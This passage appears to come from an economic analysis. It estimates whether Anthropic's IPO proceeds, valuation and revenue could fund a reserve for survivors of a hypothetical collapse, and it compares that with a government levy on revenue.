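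Investors expect profits later. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each when it went public, for about $93.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). At $300,000 a person, that would raise about 312,000 survivors to the threshold. The whole company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, or 6.5% of the extra expected debt. But that value depends on profits that a collapse would prevent, so the shares would be worth least when Mara needed the money.

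Other creditors have claims on Anthropic's earnings. The company has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That includes $69.8 billion within a year, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue.

At a lower price of $100 a point, the extra expected debt would be $270 billion, which a company worth $1.75 trillion might be able to pay over time. But at that price, raising someone from 20 to 50 points for the rest of her life would cost only $3,000, which seems far too low in a world without working hospitals.

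These accounts also affect how a government should collect money for a reserve. Between July and September 2026, a charge on operating profits would have raised nothing from either company, while a 1% charge on their combined revenue of about $27 billion would have raised about $270 million. At $300,000 a person, that would be enough for 900 survivors. A reserve large enough for a general collapse would therefore have to come mostly from governments, and they would have to contribute while they still had money.
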